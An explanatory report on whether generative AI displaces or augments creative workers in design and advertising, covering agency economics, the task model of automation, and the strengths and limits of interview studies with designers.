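# Does generative AI replace or augment creative workers? What interviews with designers and advertising workers show

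## What displacement and augmentation mean in design and advertising

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from instructions. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Designers also use image generators such as Midjourney and Adobe Firefly. In a study of agency staff, Clarke and Joffe (2025) note that companies across all industries have most often adopted AI for writing, personalised marketing and making images and video. Creative workers, meaning employees or freelancers who earn money by designing, writing, illustrating, directing or producing commercial work, do these things for a living. Since 2023 researchers have interviewed them about how the software affects their jobs. Most say that it helps them, but many also describe work that somebody has lost.

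Displacement happens when a machine does work that a person was once paid to do, reducing demand for that person's labour. Augmentation happens when AI lets a worker produce more while still doing the task. Both can happen in the same office in the same year, though people often treat them as rival answers to a single question. Understanding how they can occur together requires some idea of who does what in that office and who pays for it.

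### How agencies and design teams work

An advertising agency plans and makes advertising for client companies. Clients often choose an agency after a pitch, in which several agencies compete with trial ideas. The winning agency then assigns a team to the project. Clarke and Joffe interviewed 17 people at 12 agencies, which ranged from 50 to more than 75,000 employees. In their description, some team members manage the client, with titles such as account director or engagement manager. The rest are strategists, copywriters, art directors, designers, producers and project managers, who work under a creative director. An executive creative director supervises creative staff across several projects.

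In a campaign for a new soft drink, for example, the account director agrees on the goal and budget with the client's marketing department. The strategist studies who might buy the drink and writes a brief, a page or two on whom the advertising should reach and with what message. A copywriter, responsible for the words, and an art director, responsible for the look, then come up with ideas, often working as a pair. They sketch the best ones, perhaps as a storyboard (a film laid out in still frames), and the creative director decides which ones the client will see. Once the client approves, the producer books the photographer, film crew and actors and keeps them to the budget. Designers turn the finished pictures and text into posters, web banners and social media posts, each in many sizes and sometimes in many languages. This last stage can take more hours than coming up with the idea.

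Agencies have traditionally charged for staff time. Each role has an hourly rate, and the client pays for an estimated number of hours, either per project or through a monthly retainer. Some agencies instead charge a fixed fee per campaign or tie part of the fee to results. The pricing method matters when agencies use AI, because an agency that bills by the hour and saves 60 hours on a campaign has 60 fewer hours to invoice.

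Agencies and clients also hire freelance illustrators, retouchers, photographers and voice actors, and extra copywriters in busy months. Because freelancers aren't employees, no redundancy notice or headcount figure records it when an agency stops calling them. Other freelancers never deal with agencies and sell logos, banners and short texts directly to small businesses through online platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr.

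An in-house design team works for one employer and doesn't bill clients. Its members may design packaging or brand material, but many design interfaces (the screens of an app or website) with product managers, who decide what to build, and engineers, who build it. A designer sketches the screens, makes a clickable prototype, watches people use it and revises it. If AI shortens that cycle, the company does not automatically pay less. It can ask for more prototypes, have designers spend more time on each, or leave the next vacancy unfilled.

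Juniors learn the trade through its routine tasks. They cut products out of photographs, resize banners, collect reference pictures and write alternative headlines, and a senior colleague corrects their work. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, who work at OpenAI but were giving their own views, describe a similar progression in office work in general, where newcomers spend years taking meeting notes and writing a few memos before they get broader responsibilities. Such routine tasks are the easiest to hand to software. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, a study of 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, Hasan (2026) warns that if these tasks disappear, beginners lose their way of gaining experience. He infers this from what freelancers told him in 2025, and proposes checking it by tracking the share of platform jobs that new accounts win.

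### What the tools can do in late 2026

Image models generate pictures from written descriptions and edit existing ones. Editing is probably more useful in commercial work, where the product in an advertisement has to look like the product in the shop. Google released one such model in February 2026 and marketed it to people who need visuals in bulk at a low price (Fortin and Alessio, 2026, *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*). OpenAI's GPT Image 2 can return up to ten separate images of the same character from one request. It also reportedly spells about 99% of the lettering in its pictures correctly, whereas garbled lettering used to be the easiest way to spot a generated poster. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, brought its own image model to advertisers in July 2026 and claims that it "understands complex creative briefs the way a designer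 would" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers*).

Video generators have also improved quickly. Seedance 2.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, makes up to 30 seconds of video in a single pass, the length of a standard television commercial. Runway's Gen-4.5 gives users precise camera control and adds sound. Paid plans for some video generators start at around $7 a month. Much everyday advertising only requires many versions of an existing film, and software now targets this adaptation stage of the designer's work. In Meta's Ads Creative Studio, a marketer can change a video's length, audio, captions and closing scene, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026).

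Language models have written passable headlines, product descriptions and scripts for several years. More recently, advertising platforms have begun supplying the copy themselves. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reported in June that Meta's Ads Manager, the dashboard where advertisers set up campaigns, would not only suggest headlines but also write the text inside the image, using the results of the advertiser's past ads. Meta was also extending its translation of video voice-overs to at least 11 languages. For interface work, OpenAI's *AI for your marketing team's most ambitious work* advertises plugins that link its ChatGPT Work product to Figma and Adobe, the programs many designers use all day, with ready-made workflows for creative development and prototyping. The same models write code, so a designer can describe a screen and get a working version.

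Platforms are now combining these pieces. OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* (September 2026) that businesses could create ads for ChatGPT by writing a few prompts. Meta is testing a tool that shows marketers which of their ads perform well and why, then generates the next batch from that analysis. It learns a brand's look and tone from earlier ads. Advertisers are meant to supply context and guidance while the platform does the rest, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*. Meta is also connecting the tool to the systems of WPP, one of the largest agency groups, so agency staff will be among its users.

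Most of these descriptions come from companies that sell the tools, and the features may work less well in everyday work with demanding clients. PPC Land also reported that Meta had enrolled the outdoor retailer REI in an image-altering feature without its consent, and that a distorted picture of a bicycle ran on Instagram for about a week before anyone corrected it. But PPC Land also reported a claim by Meta's marketing chief, Alex Schultz, that even experienced creatives could not tell AI-made ads from human ones in tests of direct-response advertising, which asks the viewer to click or buy at once. Direct-response ads are the plainest kind, so we can infer little about brand films from this claim, but they make up a great deal of paid work.

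These capabilities are recent. Clarke and Joffe did their fieldwork between April and August 2024, when one of their interviewees was still using GPT-4. People interviewed then were describing much weaker software.

### Four levels of effect

AI can change work in four places: the task, the individual worker's output, the number of jobs, and the price or wage. The effects can differ, as resizing banners shows. If a designer used to spend every Friday turning one approved advertisement into thirty formats and software now does it in a few minutes, the task has been automated, meaning that AI carries out the whole task with little human involvement. The designer's output can rise, since there is now a free day for other projects. Whether the number of jobs changes depends on whether there are other projects to do. The price of banner work may fall either way, because clients soon learn that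 it takes minutes, and a drop would affect a freelancer who sells only banners sooner than an employed designer.

So automation need not cost anyone a job, and a worker who stays in the task is not safe on that account. It is easy to miss the second point because "augmentation" has two senses. Researchers who study how people use software mean a way of working: the person asks, judges, corrects and asks again, and remains responsible for the result. In economic arguments the word often carries a bigger promise, that the technology makes human labour more valuable and raises the demand for it. An art director who spends the afternoon steering an image generator is augmented in the sense of a way of working. Whether art directors as a group are augmented in the economic sense depends on how many of them agencies want and at what pay, and nothing in that afternoon settles it. In what follows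 the word refers to the worker's output alone, and jobs and pay remain separate questions. (Clarke and Joffe go further and argue that the choice between replacement and augmentation is itself badly put.)

### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) sets out a standard way for economists to relate tasks to jobs, and much of the debate about AI and employment uses its vocabulary.

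The model treats production as a long list of tasks. People do some of them, and capital, which includes machines and software, does the others. Automation means that capital takes over tasks from people. The quantity of interest is the demand for labour, which one can measure by the total wage bill:

wage bill = value added × labour share

Value added is what a business earns after paying its outside suppliers, and the labour share is the fraction of it that goes to workers. Automation lowers the labour share because workers do fewer of the tasks. This is the displacement effect. Automation also raises value added because the product becomes cheaper to make and the business can sell more of it. This increases demand for workers in the tasks they still do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the productivity effect.

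In a hypothetical example of how the two combine, an agency has value added of $10 million and pays 60% of it, or $6 million, to staff. Software then takes over part of the work, and the labour share drops to 50%. If cheaper campaigns bring in enough new business to raise value added by 10%, to $11 million, staff receive $5.5 million. The agency has grown and become more productive, but it needs less labour than before. Value added would have to rise by 20%, to $12 million, to restore the original wage bill.

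The third force in the model is the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. These tasks raise the labour share, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. If the agency in the example starts selling a service that only people can perform, and the labour share recovers to 55%, the wage bill comes to $6.05 million, slightly more than before the software arrived. In advertising, after the REI episode, a retailer might well pay someone to inspect every picture a platform generates in its name. It is less clear that this work would take as many hours as the retouching that came before it, or that it would go to the same people.

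In this model, a mediocre substitute can be worse for workers as a whole than an excellent one. Software that is only slightly cheaper than a person still takes over the whole task, so the displacement effect is just as large, but it lowers costs very little, so the productivity effect is small. According to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a plain-language digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), technologies reduce demand for labour and push wages down when their displacement effect is larger than their productivity effect, and otherwise raise demand.

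We cannot tell from theory alone which case applies. Using industry data to break down past changes in employment, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower job growth of the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, above all in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Their finding is a reason not to assume that new tasks always appear in time, but it concerns earlier machines, mostly in factories, and whole industries. Even if an economy replaces every lost hour of copywriting with an hour of nursing, the copywriters will still have lost their trade. Because the wage bill is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, a fall in it can mean fewer jobs, lower pay, or both.

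### What the public positions predict

The most quoted forecast about creative work comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Adam Brotman and Andy Sack, two business consultants, asked him for their book *Our AI Journey* what artificial general intelligence (AGI) would mean for marketers. Altman answered that AI would handle "95% of what marketers use agencies, strategists, and creative professionals for today," almost instantly and at almost no cost. The remark became widely known in March 2024 through Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says AI Will Handle "95%" of Marketing Work*. People who repeat it usually leave out that Altman was describing the world after AGI, which he defined for the book as AI that can make new scientific discoveries on its own. He expected AGI in "5 years, give or take, maybe slightly longer," which means by about 2029.

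The forecast is also about tasks, and Altman has been far less gloomy about jobs. In October 2023 he argued that every century or so technology makes about half of all jobs irrelevant or changes them completely. He said this did not frighten him and that people should worry about the speed instead (Fortune, 2023). In May 2026 he told a bank's conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and was "delighted to be wrong". He now thought a "jobs apocalypse" unlikely because people care about dealing with other people, though he added that the risk remained. Reuters noted that he cited no employment figures and that HSBC, Amazon and other companies had announced that AI was replacing some of their jobs (*OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'*, Claims Journal, 2026). By October he was saying that AI would upend jobs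 and urging young people to start businesses (Fore, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his 'chronic disappointment' in Gen Z*, 2026).

A Goldman Sachs report quoted by Clarke and Joffe listed logo design, copywriting, translation and voice-over as work that free or cheap tools could displace. Clients can buy each of these from a freelancer, one piece at a time.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that cheaper advertising will mean more of it. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg*, a public interview from 2025, he described a system in which a business states its goal and what it will pay for results, connects its bank account, and need not supply any creative material. He thought that specialist creative firms would carry on and that agencies would probably keep their clients. The change would reach small businesses that had been "hacking something together," for which Meta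 could generate and test some 4,000 versions of an ad. He guessed that advertising, historically about 1% of world output, would grow to a larger share. He also gave an example of how automation can create jobs. Telephone support for Meta's billions of users has never been affordable, but if AI answered 90% of the questions, it might become worth hiring people to answer the other 10%. He acknowledged that in a deep recession companies might use AI just to save money.

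Zuckerberg repeated the idea more bluntly elsewhere, saying that businesses "don't need any creative," and the trade press took it as a threat to agencies. Mediaweek reported that two Meta employees then insisted on LinkedIn that agencies would remain important partners. Meta has an interest in reassuring agencies, since they buy a great deal of its advertising space. A contributor to MediaPost's *Marketing's Metamorphosis* answered Altman by advising agencies to specialise in particular industries and in the AI platforms those industries use. This is sensible advice for one agency, but there may not be enough specialised work for all of them.

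### One agency, before and after

Whether a productivity gain eliminates jobs depends on how many more orders it brings in.

An agency that makes 100 campaigns a year at 200 hours each needs 20,000 hours of work, or 12.5 full-time jobs at 1,600 hours a year. If AI cuts the time per campaign to 140 hours and clients still order 100 campaigns, the agency needs 14,000 hours, or 8.75 jobs. To keep all 12.5 jobs, it would have to sell about 143 campaigns (20,000 ÷ 140), 43% more than before.

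The most likely reason for clients to order 43% more campaigns is a lower price. If the agency bills by the hour and keeps its rates the same, the price of a campaign falls by 30%, as the hours do. Economists measure how strongly buyers respond with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought divided by the percentage fall in the price. For changes this large, they calculate both percentages from the midpoint between the old and new values, so orders rise by 35% and the price falls by 35%. Keeping all the jobs therefore requires an elasticity of exactly 1, at which clients get more campaigns for the same total spending. The table applies other constant elasticities to the same agency.

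| Price elasticity of demand | Campaigns a year | Full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (orders do not change) | 100 | 8.75 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 143 | 12.5 |
| 1.5 | 171 | 14.9 |

Zuckerberg's guess that advertising will take a larger share of world output as it becomes cheaper implies an elasticity above 1. But his guess is about total spending on advertising, most of which buys space and airtime, so Meta could earn more from every advertiser while agencies sold fewer hours of work.

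The requirement also depends on how the agency charges. If it keeps half of the saving and lowers its price by only 15%, orders must still rise by 43% to fill everyone's time, which now takes an elasticity of about 2.2. If it charges a fixed fee and doesn't cut the price, nothing draws in new clients, and the owners can either let people go or spend the spare hours on better campaigns, which many creative people would prefer. Competition limits how long the agency has this choice, because a rival with the same software can offer the old quality for less. Hasan's freelancers describe something like this, a market in which the price of a task follows the time it takes.

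The calculation leaves out clients who stop using the agency because they can now make the campaign themselves, which would reduce orders whatever the agency charged. It also treats all hours as alike, although the 60 that AI saves will come disproportionately from the routine work that juniors learn from.

With orders unchanged, each remaining full-timer at the agency now completes the equivalent of more than eleven campaigns a year, up from eight. These workers may well find the work more interesting, and if a researcher asks whether AI has replaced or helped them, they will truthfully answer that it has helped. But 3.75 of the agency's 12.5 jobs have gone. The same 60-hour saving helped the remaining workers and eliminated those jobs.

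## How interview studies are made and what they can show

A researcher who visited that agency a year later would meet only the people who still worked there. In most interview studies of AI in creative work, researchers likewise speak to people who are still doing the work, usually by video call. The interviews are commonly semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer prepares a list of questions but may reorder them and follow up on interesting answers. A typical study covers 15 to 30 people, and the researchers report themes and quotations more often than percentages. The conclusions a study can support about tasks, jobs and pay depend on whom the researchers interviewed, when, and how they condensed many hours of talk into a few themes.

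### One study from start to finish

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe their procedure in unusual detail in *User Experience Design Professionals’ Perceptions of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They studied how user experience (UX) designers, who work out how an app or website looks and behaves, perceived generative AI tools, and what opportunities and risks these designers expected. They did not set out to count jobs.

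To find interviewees, the team posted a screening questionnaire on LinkedIn and other social networks and sent it to mailing lists, including those of design schools. All 48 people who replied met the criteria, but only 20 gave an interview, so the interviewees had in effect selected themselves twice, first by replying and then by agreeing to talk. They worked at 15 companies in Europe and the United States. Half were at firms with more than 10,000 employees, and only four were at firms with fewer than 50. All 20 used ChatGPT regularly. Many other researchers add snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests further people to ask. This reaches people who ignore messages from strangers, but it can make the sample less varied because acquaintances tend to resemble one another.

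The interviews took place online between April and July 2023 and lasted about an hour each. One researcher asked the questions while another took notes, and they recorded the audio. After introductory questions about the designer's background and working methods, they spent 20 minutes on attitudes to AI and another 20 on how people and AI might divide the work in future. During the discussion of future work, they showed YouTube demonstrations of AI design tools, which gave every interviewee the same thing to react to. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback that the designers watched these tools but did not try them.

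The interviews are then transcribed, and punctuation can change what a speaker seems to mean. The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke repeat a colleague's example of two different remarks made from the same words, "I hate it, you know. I do" and "I hate it. You know I do". Their *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (2006), among the most widely used guides to analysing interviews, describes a method in which the researcher reads the transcripts repeatedly, gives short labels (codes) to interesting passages, groups the codes into candidate themes, checks these against the passages and the whole set of interviews, defines and names the themes that remain, and writes them up. In practice researchers go back and forth between these phases.

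Suppose a designer says: "Cutting out product shots used to take me all Monday. Now it's ten minutes. When Anna left, we didn't replace her." A coder might label the first two sentences "routine task faster" and the third "vacancy left unfilled". The passage contains evidence about both a task and a job, and a coder whose only label was "benefits of AI" would miss the evidence about the job. The designer hasn't said that AI was the reason Anna wasn't replaced, so a good interviewer would ask whether it was.

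In the UX study, five researchers independently coded the transcripts using four broad categories derived from their questions. They then met for half a day and turned the results into 415 digital cards, each with a quotation, the interviewee's number and a one-sentence summary. They sorted similar cards together and arrived at six themes. Some researchers stop before this last stage. Braun and Clarke say that the worst thematic analyses they have read simply use the interview questions as themes. In a study of AI at work, the themes might then be "benefits", "risks" and "the future", and the reader would learn little beyond what the researchers had asked.

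A common check is to have a second person code the same passages and to measure how often the two agree, with a correction for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80% of passages, and each applies a label to half of them, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so κ is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. Li and colleagues did not calculate such a figure and instead settled differences in daily meetings and workshops. Discussion can improve the labels, but a junior researcher may defer to a senior one. Agreement between coders is evidence that they read the transcript the same way, but not that the interviewee's account was accurate.

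Readers should also be careful with the word "many". Braun and Clarke set no minimum number of interviews for a theme, because a rare remark may matter more to the research question than a common one. In one of Clarke's studies, of 26 television talk shows, the key themes each appeared in between 2 and 22 shows. Braun and Clarke admit that researchers use phrases like "many participants" partly to persuade readers that a theme is real, and they question how informative such phrases are. Without a count, these phrases give very little information about how widespread job loss is.

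### Variants of the method

Researchers who practise reflexive thematic analysis accept their own judgement as part of the coding. They regard themes as something they construct, and they tell the reader who they are. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026), in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption*, report that the lead author used to be a UX designer at a machine-learning company, and that the team's training made them alert to conflicts between managers' metrics and designers' own standards. Readers can take this background into account, but they can't check whether a team with other sympathies would have constructed the same themes from the same transcripts.

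Clarke and Joffe's interviews with agency staff belong to ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies the everyday methods people use to make their work understandable and acceptable to others. When an art director describes telling ChatGPT to write as a 35-year-old pharmaceutical specialist, an ethnomethodologist asks what this instruction accomplishes in that office, for that client, rather than how many art directors do the same. Clarke and Joffe went back to some interviewees for a closer look, in some cases at the prompts and responses. They say explicitly that they are not claiming a general truth, so citing their 17 interviews as proof that AI does or doesn't replace agency staff goes beyond what they claim. One of the two works at Google, which sells generative AI.

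Some researchers study people in groups. Cha and colleagues held online workshops of about two and a half hours with 15 designers and design researchers, split into five groups. In three of the groups, everyone came from the same organisation. Participants chose an invented situation, such as an order from management to use AI, and used digital sticky notes to work out how their own workplace would handle it. This let the researchers watch colleagues negotiate, which they could not do in one-to-one interviews. Because people hold things back in front of colleagues, the researchers also interviewed all but one participant alone for about half an hour. Invented situations let people talk about their employer without accusing anyone, but the researcher then has to judge which details come from real experience.

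In a repeated-interview study, researchers return to the same people after some months or years. This suits a fast-changing technology, and it is particularly useful for studying job loss because it can show who has left design by the second round, provided that the researchers keep looking for people whose work email has stopped working. If they drop everyone who fails to reply, the second round will look misleadingly better than the first.

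The number of publications is a poor guide to the number of interviews. Dowsett (2026), in *Expertise, Identity, and the Blurring of Everyday Work*, interviewed 56 designers in the United Kingdom for a doctoral thesis and wrote three papers from the data, each with a different analysis. Such papers may agree with one another, but they all draw on the same interviews.

### How many interviews are enough

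Researchers often justify their sample size by saying they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new information, codes or themes. Li and colleagues defended their 20 interviews by citing a saturation threshold of 17 from sociological research and an average of 15 for remote interview studies in their own field.

Some evidence supports numbers of this order. In *To saturate or not to saturate*, Braun and Clarke review attempts to measure saturation. Greg Guest and colleagues found 94% of their most frequently used codes within the first six interviews and 97% within twelve. Monique Hennink's team, which had 25 interviews, identified the common issues after nine. They needed 16 to 24 to fully understand the rarer and more abstract ideas, and for some of these even 25 were too few. Guest and colleagues had warned that their interviewees were fairly alike, their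 aims narrow and their questions much the same for everyone. Later researchers often cite twelve interviews without the warning. One article credits Braun and Clarke with recommending at least twelve, which they say they never did.

They think saturation suits reflexive analysis poorly, since a researcher who keeps thinking can always find something new, and they suspect that many authors use the word mainly to satisfy reviewers. Naeem, Ozuem and colleagues, in *Demystification and Actualisation of Data Saturation in Qualitative Research Through Thematic Analysis*, defend it as a sign that researchers have explored their data fully and that the findings are robust. A more practical difficulty for studying displacement is that saturation depends on whom the researchers interview. If all the interviewees still have jobs, later interviews will probably repeat earlier ones, and the researchers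 will reach saturation quickly without having heard from anyone who was dismissed.

Probability gives a clearer idea of what a small sample can do. Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, proposed a tool that starts from how common the rarest theme of interest is likely to be. If a share p of a trade holds some view, and a researcher interviews n people at random, the chance of hearing the view at least once is

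1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a view that 10% of designers hold, 17 interviews give 1 − 0.9¹⁷, which is 83%.

| Random interviews | Chance of hearing a view that 10% hold | Chance of hearing a view that 5% hold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 26% |
| 12 | 72% | 46% |
| 17 | 83% | 58% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% |

So a small study is quite good at finding out that something exists, though less good than the 83% suggests, because people don't mention everything they think. Fugard and Potts consider the case in which there is only a 50% chance that an interviewee who holds a view voices it and the researcher notices. A view that 10% hold is then as hard to find as one that 5% hold, and the chance of finding it in 17 interviews falls to 58%. A researcher who wants to hear the view from at least two people before calling it a pattern has a 52% chance of doing so, even if everyone who holds it mentions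 it.

Small samples are bad at measuring how common a view is. Suppose 16 of 30 interviewees, or 53%, say that they have lost work to AI. The usual 95% range for the true share contains every value p that satisfies

|16/30 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/30)

and it runs from 36% to 70%. The finding would therefore fit a trade in which about a third of people have lost work and also one in which more than two thirds have. To get within five percentage points either way, a researcher would need about 385 random interviews. The calculation also flatters the real studies, whose interviewees are not a random sample and sometimes work together. Four designers from one company have the same boss and the same AI policy, so they provide less information about the trade than four strangers would.

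In *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, Braun and Clarke argue that Fugard and Potts treat themes like diamonds scattered on a beach, which a researcher will find by walking far enough. They think researchers create themes, as a baker makes a cake, and that a larger sample can lead to shallower analysis. This seems right for a question such as what designers mean by originality. But whether a designer lost a client last year doesn't depend on how the researcher interprets the transcript, so Fugard and Potts's sample-size calculation applies to events of that sort.

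### Who is missing from the sample

The most serious problem for research on displacement is survivor bias, which occurs when researchers interview only people still in a trade. Suppose 30 of 100 designers lose their jobs and leave the trade, and 60 of the remaining 70 say that AI helps them. A researcher who interviews all 70 will correctly report that 86% of working designers say AI helps them (60 ÷ 70). But only 60% of the original 100 still work in design and say that AI helps them.

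The 86% would rise to 100% if the ten unhappy designers also left the following year, because all 60 who remained would say AI helps them. The share of the original hundred would still be 60%. A researcher can correct the figure by multiplying the share of satisfied people among those who stayed by the proportion who stayed, here 0.86 × 0.70. Interviews with current staff provide only the first number. The second has to come from payroll data, a census of the trade or a deliberate search for people who left. Even a complete record of departures wouldn't show how many of the 30 lost their jobs because of AI.

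The usual ways of recruiting make this worse. Li and colleagues interviewed people who were working in companies at the time. Someone who has left design to teach or drive a taxi has less reason to answer a LinkedIn post for UX designers, and in snowball sampling, working designers refer researchers to other working designers. Researchers can look for people who have left through trade unions, former colleagues and inactive freelance accounts, but this takes longer.

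Many researchers also interview only people who use AI, as Clarke and Joffe did. This makes sense for a study of how people use it, but it leaves out people who tried the tools and gave up, and those who refuse to use them. The remaining interviewees have mostly kept using the software because they find it useful, so we should expect them to describe it that way.

### What interviewees have reason to say

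Even in a perfect sample, the interviewees would have a stake in the answer. An experienced designer who tells an interviewer that software could do the job is belittling 15 years of their own skill, and Li and colleagues noticed that experienced designers were defensive about the idea. These designers may still be right that they can't be replaced, but their confidence is weak evidence for it.

Employers' attitudes to AI can influence what workers tell researchers. One participant in the workshops that Cha and colleagues ran worried that automating his own tasks would make him look replaceable to his company's leaders. A person with that worry has a reason to play down how much AI does. Some participants in the same study felt they had to show enthusiasm for AI because their organisation expected it, which gives them a reason to overstate it. Anonymity helps, and so does interviewing people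 at home, which Clarke and Joffe thought made them more candid. But colleagues in a group workshop can still recognise each other, even if the researchers disguise their names in print.

Interviewees' accounts of their clients are second-hand. A freelance illustrator whose orders fall from ten a month to six knows the size of the drop but usually has to guess the cause, because few clients explain why they stopped ordering. They may be using Midjourney, or they may have found a cheaper illustrator, cut their marketing budgets or gone out of business. Similarly, agency staff who say that clients distrust AI images know what clients say in meetings but much less about what the clients' own marketing departments make afterwards. An interview with the illustrator is therefore good evidence that income fell, but poor evidence that AI caused the fall unless the client gave a reason.

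Sociologists have argued for decades about a more general gap between what people say and what they do. In *Talk Is Cheap*, Jerolmack and Khan (2014) call inferring behaviour from talk the "attitudinal fallacy". Their oldest example comes from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. In 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, one proprietor turned them away. Six months later LaPiere asked the same proprietors whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes. In a more recent study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, employers' survey answers implied that 61.7% would call back a Black applicant who had been in prison. When such men applied, 14.7% got a call back.

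The proprietors behaved better than they said they would and the employers behaved worse, so there is no standard correction for predicting what people will do from what they say. The two can match closely. In studies of voting, the measure of consistency between attitude and behaviour reaches 0.85. For AI, the most doubtful statements are those about the future or about hypothetical cases, such as a creative director's assurance that the agency would never let a machine write a campaign. Reports of past events are more reliable but can also be wrong. Factory workers in one of Jerolmack and Khan's examples exaggerated how often they went to union meetings, apparently because they were describing how often they pictured themselves going. A designer's estimate of the hours AI saves may be inaccurate for the same reason, so researchers compare such estimates with usage records where they can.

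### When the interviews took place

Interviewees have in mind the software that existed when they were interviewed, and academic publishing adds most of a year before the findings appear.

| Study | Participants | Fieldwork | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20 UX designers | April to July 2023 | May 2024 |
| Clarke and Joffe | 17 agency workers | April to August 2024 | May 2025 |
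| Cha and colleagues | 15 designers and design researchers | May to July 2025 | April 2026 |

The videos in the 2023 interviews showed a January 2023 version of ChatGPT and version 4 of Midjourney, both long out of date. Naqvi, He and Kaur (2025), who also study design work, write that AI's advance makes its long-term effect hard to capture. Dowsett attributes the shortage of research on creative work partly to the time it takes to publish.

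In an old interview, remarks about what AI can't do go out of date first. Descriptions of how an agency charges, who takes the blame for a bad campaign or why a manager distrusts a tool stay accurate longer, because organisations change more slowly than software. Older interviews probably also understate AI's effects on jobs. An employer may need a year or two to turn saved hours into a smaller team, since many wait for someone to resign, and few had had that long by 2023.

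### Why researchers still ask

Interviews can reveal things that observation misses. In *Using Interviews to Understand Why*, Small and Cook (2021) point out that an observer can't easily see a decision not to act. Much displacement in creative work happens this way, such as when an agency leaves a vacancy open or a client doesn't renew a retainer. Small and Cook also note that people under someone else's power often hide their views by adjusting their behaviour, so a researcher who only watched an office would mistake obedience for agreement. For example, an employee may use the company's AI tool every day because a manager checks.

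They list five ways in which stated reasons can mislead. A manager explaining why the agency never replaced a copywriter, for example, may lie (deception) or misremember (recall error). The manager may also give whatever reason sounds most sensible now (reasonableness bias), describe as a plan something that nobody decided (intentionality bias), or name only AI when a lost account and a hiring freeze also mattered (single-motive bias). Each problem needs a different remedy. An email from the time helps against recall error, and a direct question about other reasons helps against single-motive bias.

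Other defenders reject the contrast between talk and action. According to *Interviews and Inference* (Tavory 2020), Michèle Lamont and Ann Swidler replied to *Talk Is Cheap* that talk is itself a kind of action. In an advertising agency, for example, an art director who persuades a client that a person must supervise every AI image creates billable hours by talking. Jerolmack and Khan themselves accept that researchers can use interviews to reconstruct past events and to learn how people feel about their situation, as long as nobody presents the accounts as observed behaviour.

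Interviews are most useful for discovering mechanisms, the steps by which one thing leads to another. Suppose an agency's headcount falls from 12 to 9 in the year after it buys an AI subscription. The agency may have lost a client, the software may have saved enough hours to do without three people, or a client may have used the same software to take the work in-house. In the last case, the client's use of AI led to the job losses, which the agency's own usage records would not show. A researcher could learn this from a single interview with the account director who spoke to the client, but would need other evidence to find out how many agencies had lost work this way.

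## Interviews with designers employed in companies

Salaried designers still earn the same when their tasks get faster. Freelancers notice quickly when orders fall, but salaried designers may not notice a drop in demand until their employer leaves a post empty or announces redundancies. Employed designers can therefore describe from experience how their tasks have changed, but much of what they say about jobs is worry and prediction. Their answers also changed considerably between 2023 and 2025.

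### Confidence in 2023

Li and colleagues interviewed 20 UX designers in the spring and summer of 2023. Eleven had more than five years' experience and seven had less than three. The designers were mostly confident. All 20 called AI a helper or assistant, and they thought "augmentation" described its role well. They agreed it could take over repetitive work, such as filling mock-ups with placeholder text or drawing rough layouts. Many reserved understanding users, working with colleagues, having original ideas and making the final decision for themselves. One designer disliked the word "replace" and wanted AI apprentices to fill in the colours while people did the creative and complex parts.

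Some of their reasons were better than others. One designer argued that a model draws on the past work it was trained on, whereas human originality looks forward. Several said that they enjoyed design and didn't want to give it up, which is a good reason for a designer to keep a task but not for an employer to keep paying a designer to do it.

A stronger reason is how designers spend their week. The complaint Li and colleagues heard most often was that UX designers spend over half their time dealing with clients, managers, developers and other stakeholders. If software halved the time needed for everything else, a designer who spends half the week with stakeholders would save only a quarter of the week. This limits displacement, but a team of four would still have only enough work for three unless its employer found more for it to do.

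The designers were also confident because the software was weak. After watching the demonstration videos, they listed what a person still had to do: redraw icons and buttons, regenerate images at a higher resolution, and turn visual ideas into written prompts. One had spent hours adjusting prompts in Midjourney without getting the picture she wanted. Another had asked ChatGPT for code that didn't work as hoped. All of them said that AI output needed so much checking and correction that it might not save time. One designer might start to worry only if the technology could accurately simulate a designer's reasoning.

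The designers were gloomier about beginners. Mainly senior designers raised the loss of skills. They said that juniors could get less practice if AI does the routine tasks, and that companies might hire people to write prompts in place of junior designers. One senior designer asked how such people would get the training that design schools and design work provide. One interviewee expected designers to become generalists, while another expected them to specialise in an ever narrower range of tasks and lose sight of the whole project. Some also worried about themselves. The designer who wanted AI apprentices feared turning into "more of an editor" who could no longer start from a blank canvas.

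One remark about a startup is more directly relevant to jobs. The company had no UX writer, the person who writes the words on buttons, menus and error messages, and its designers often used ChatGPT to check that text. Nobody had lost a job there, but designers and ChatGPT were sharing a task that larger companies may pay a specialist to do, so the startup had one less reason to hire one as it grew.

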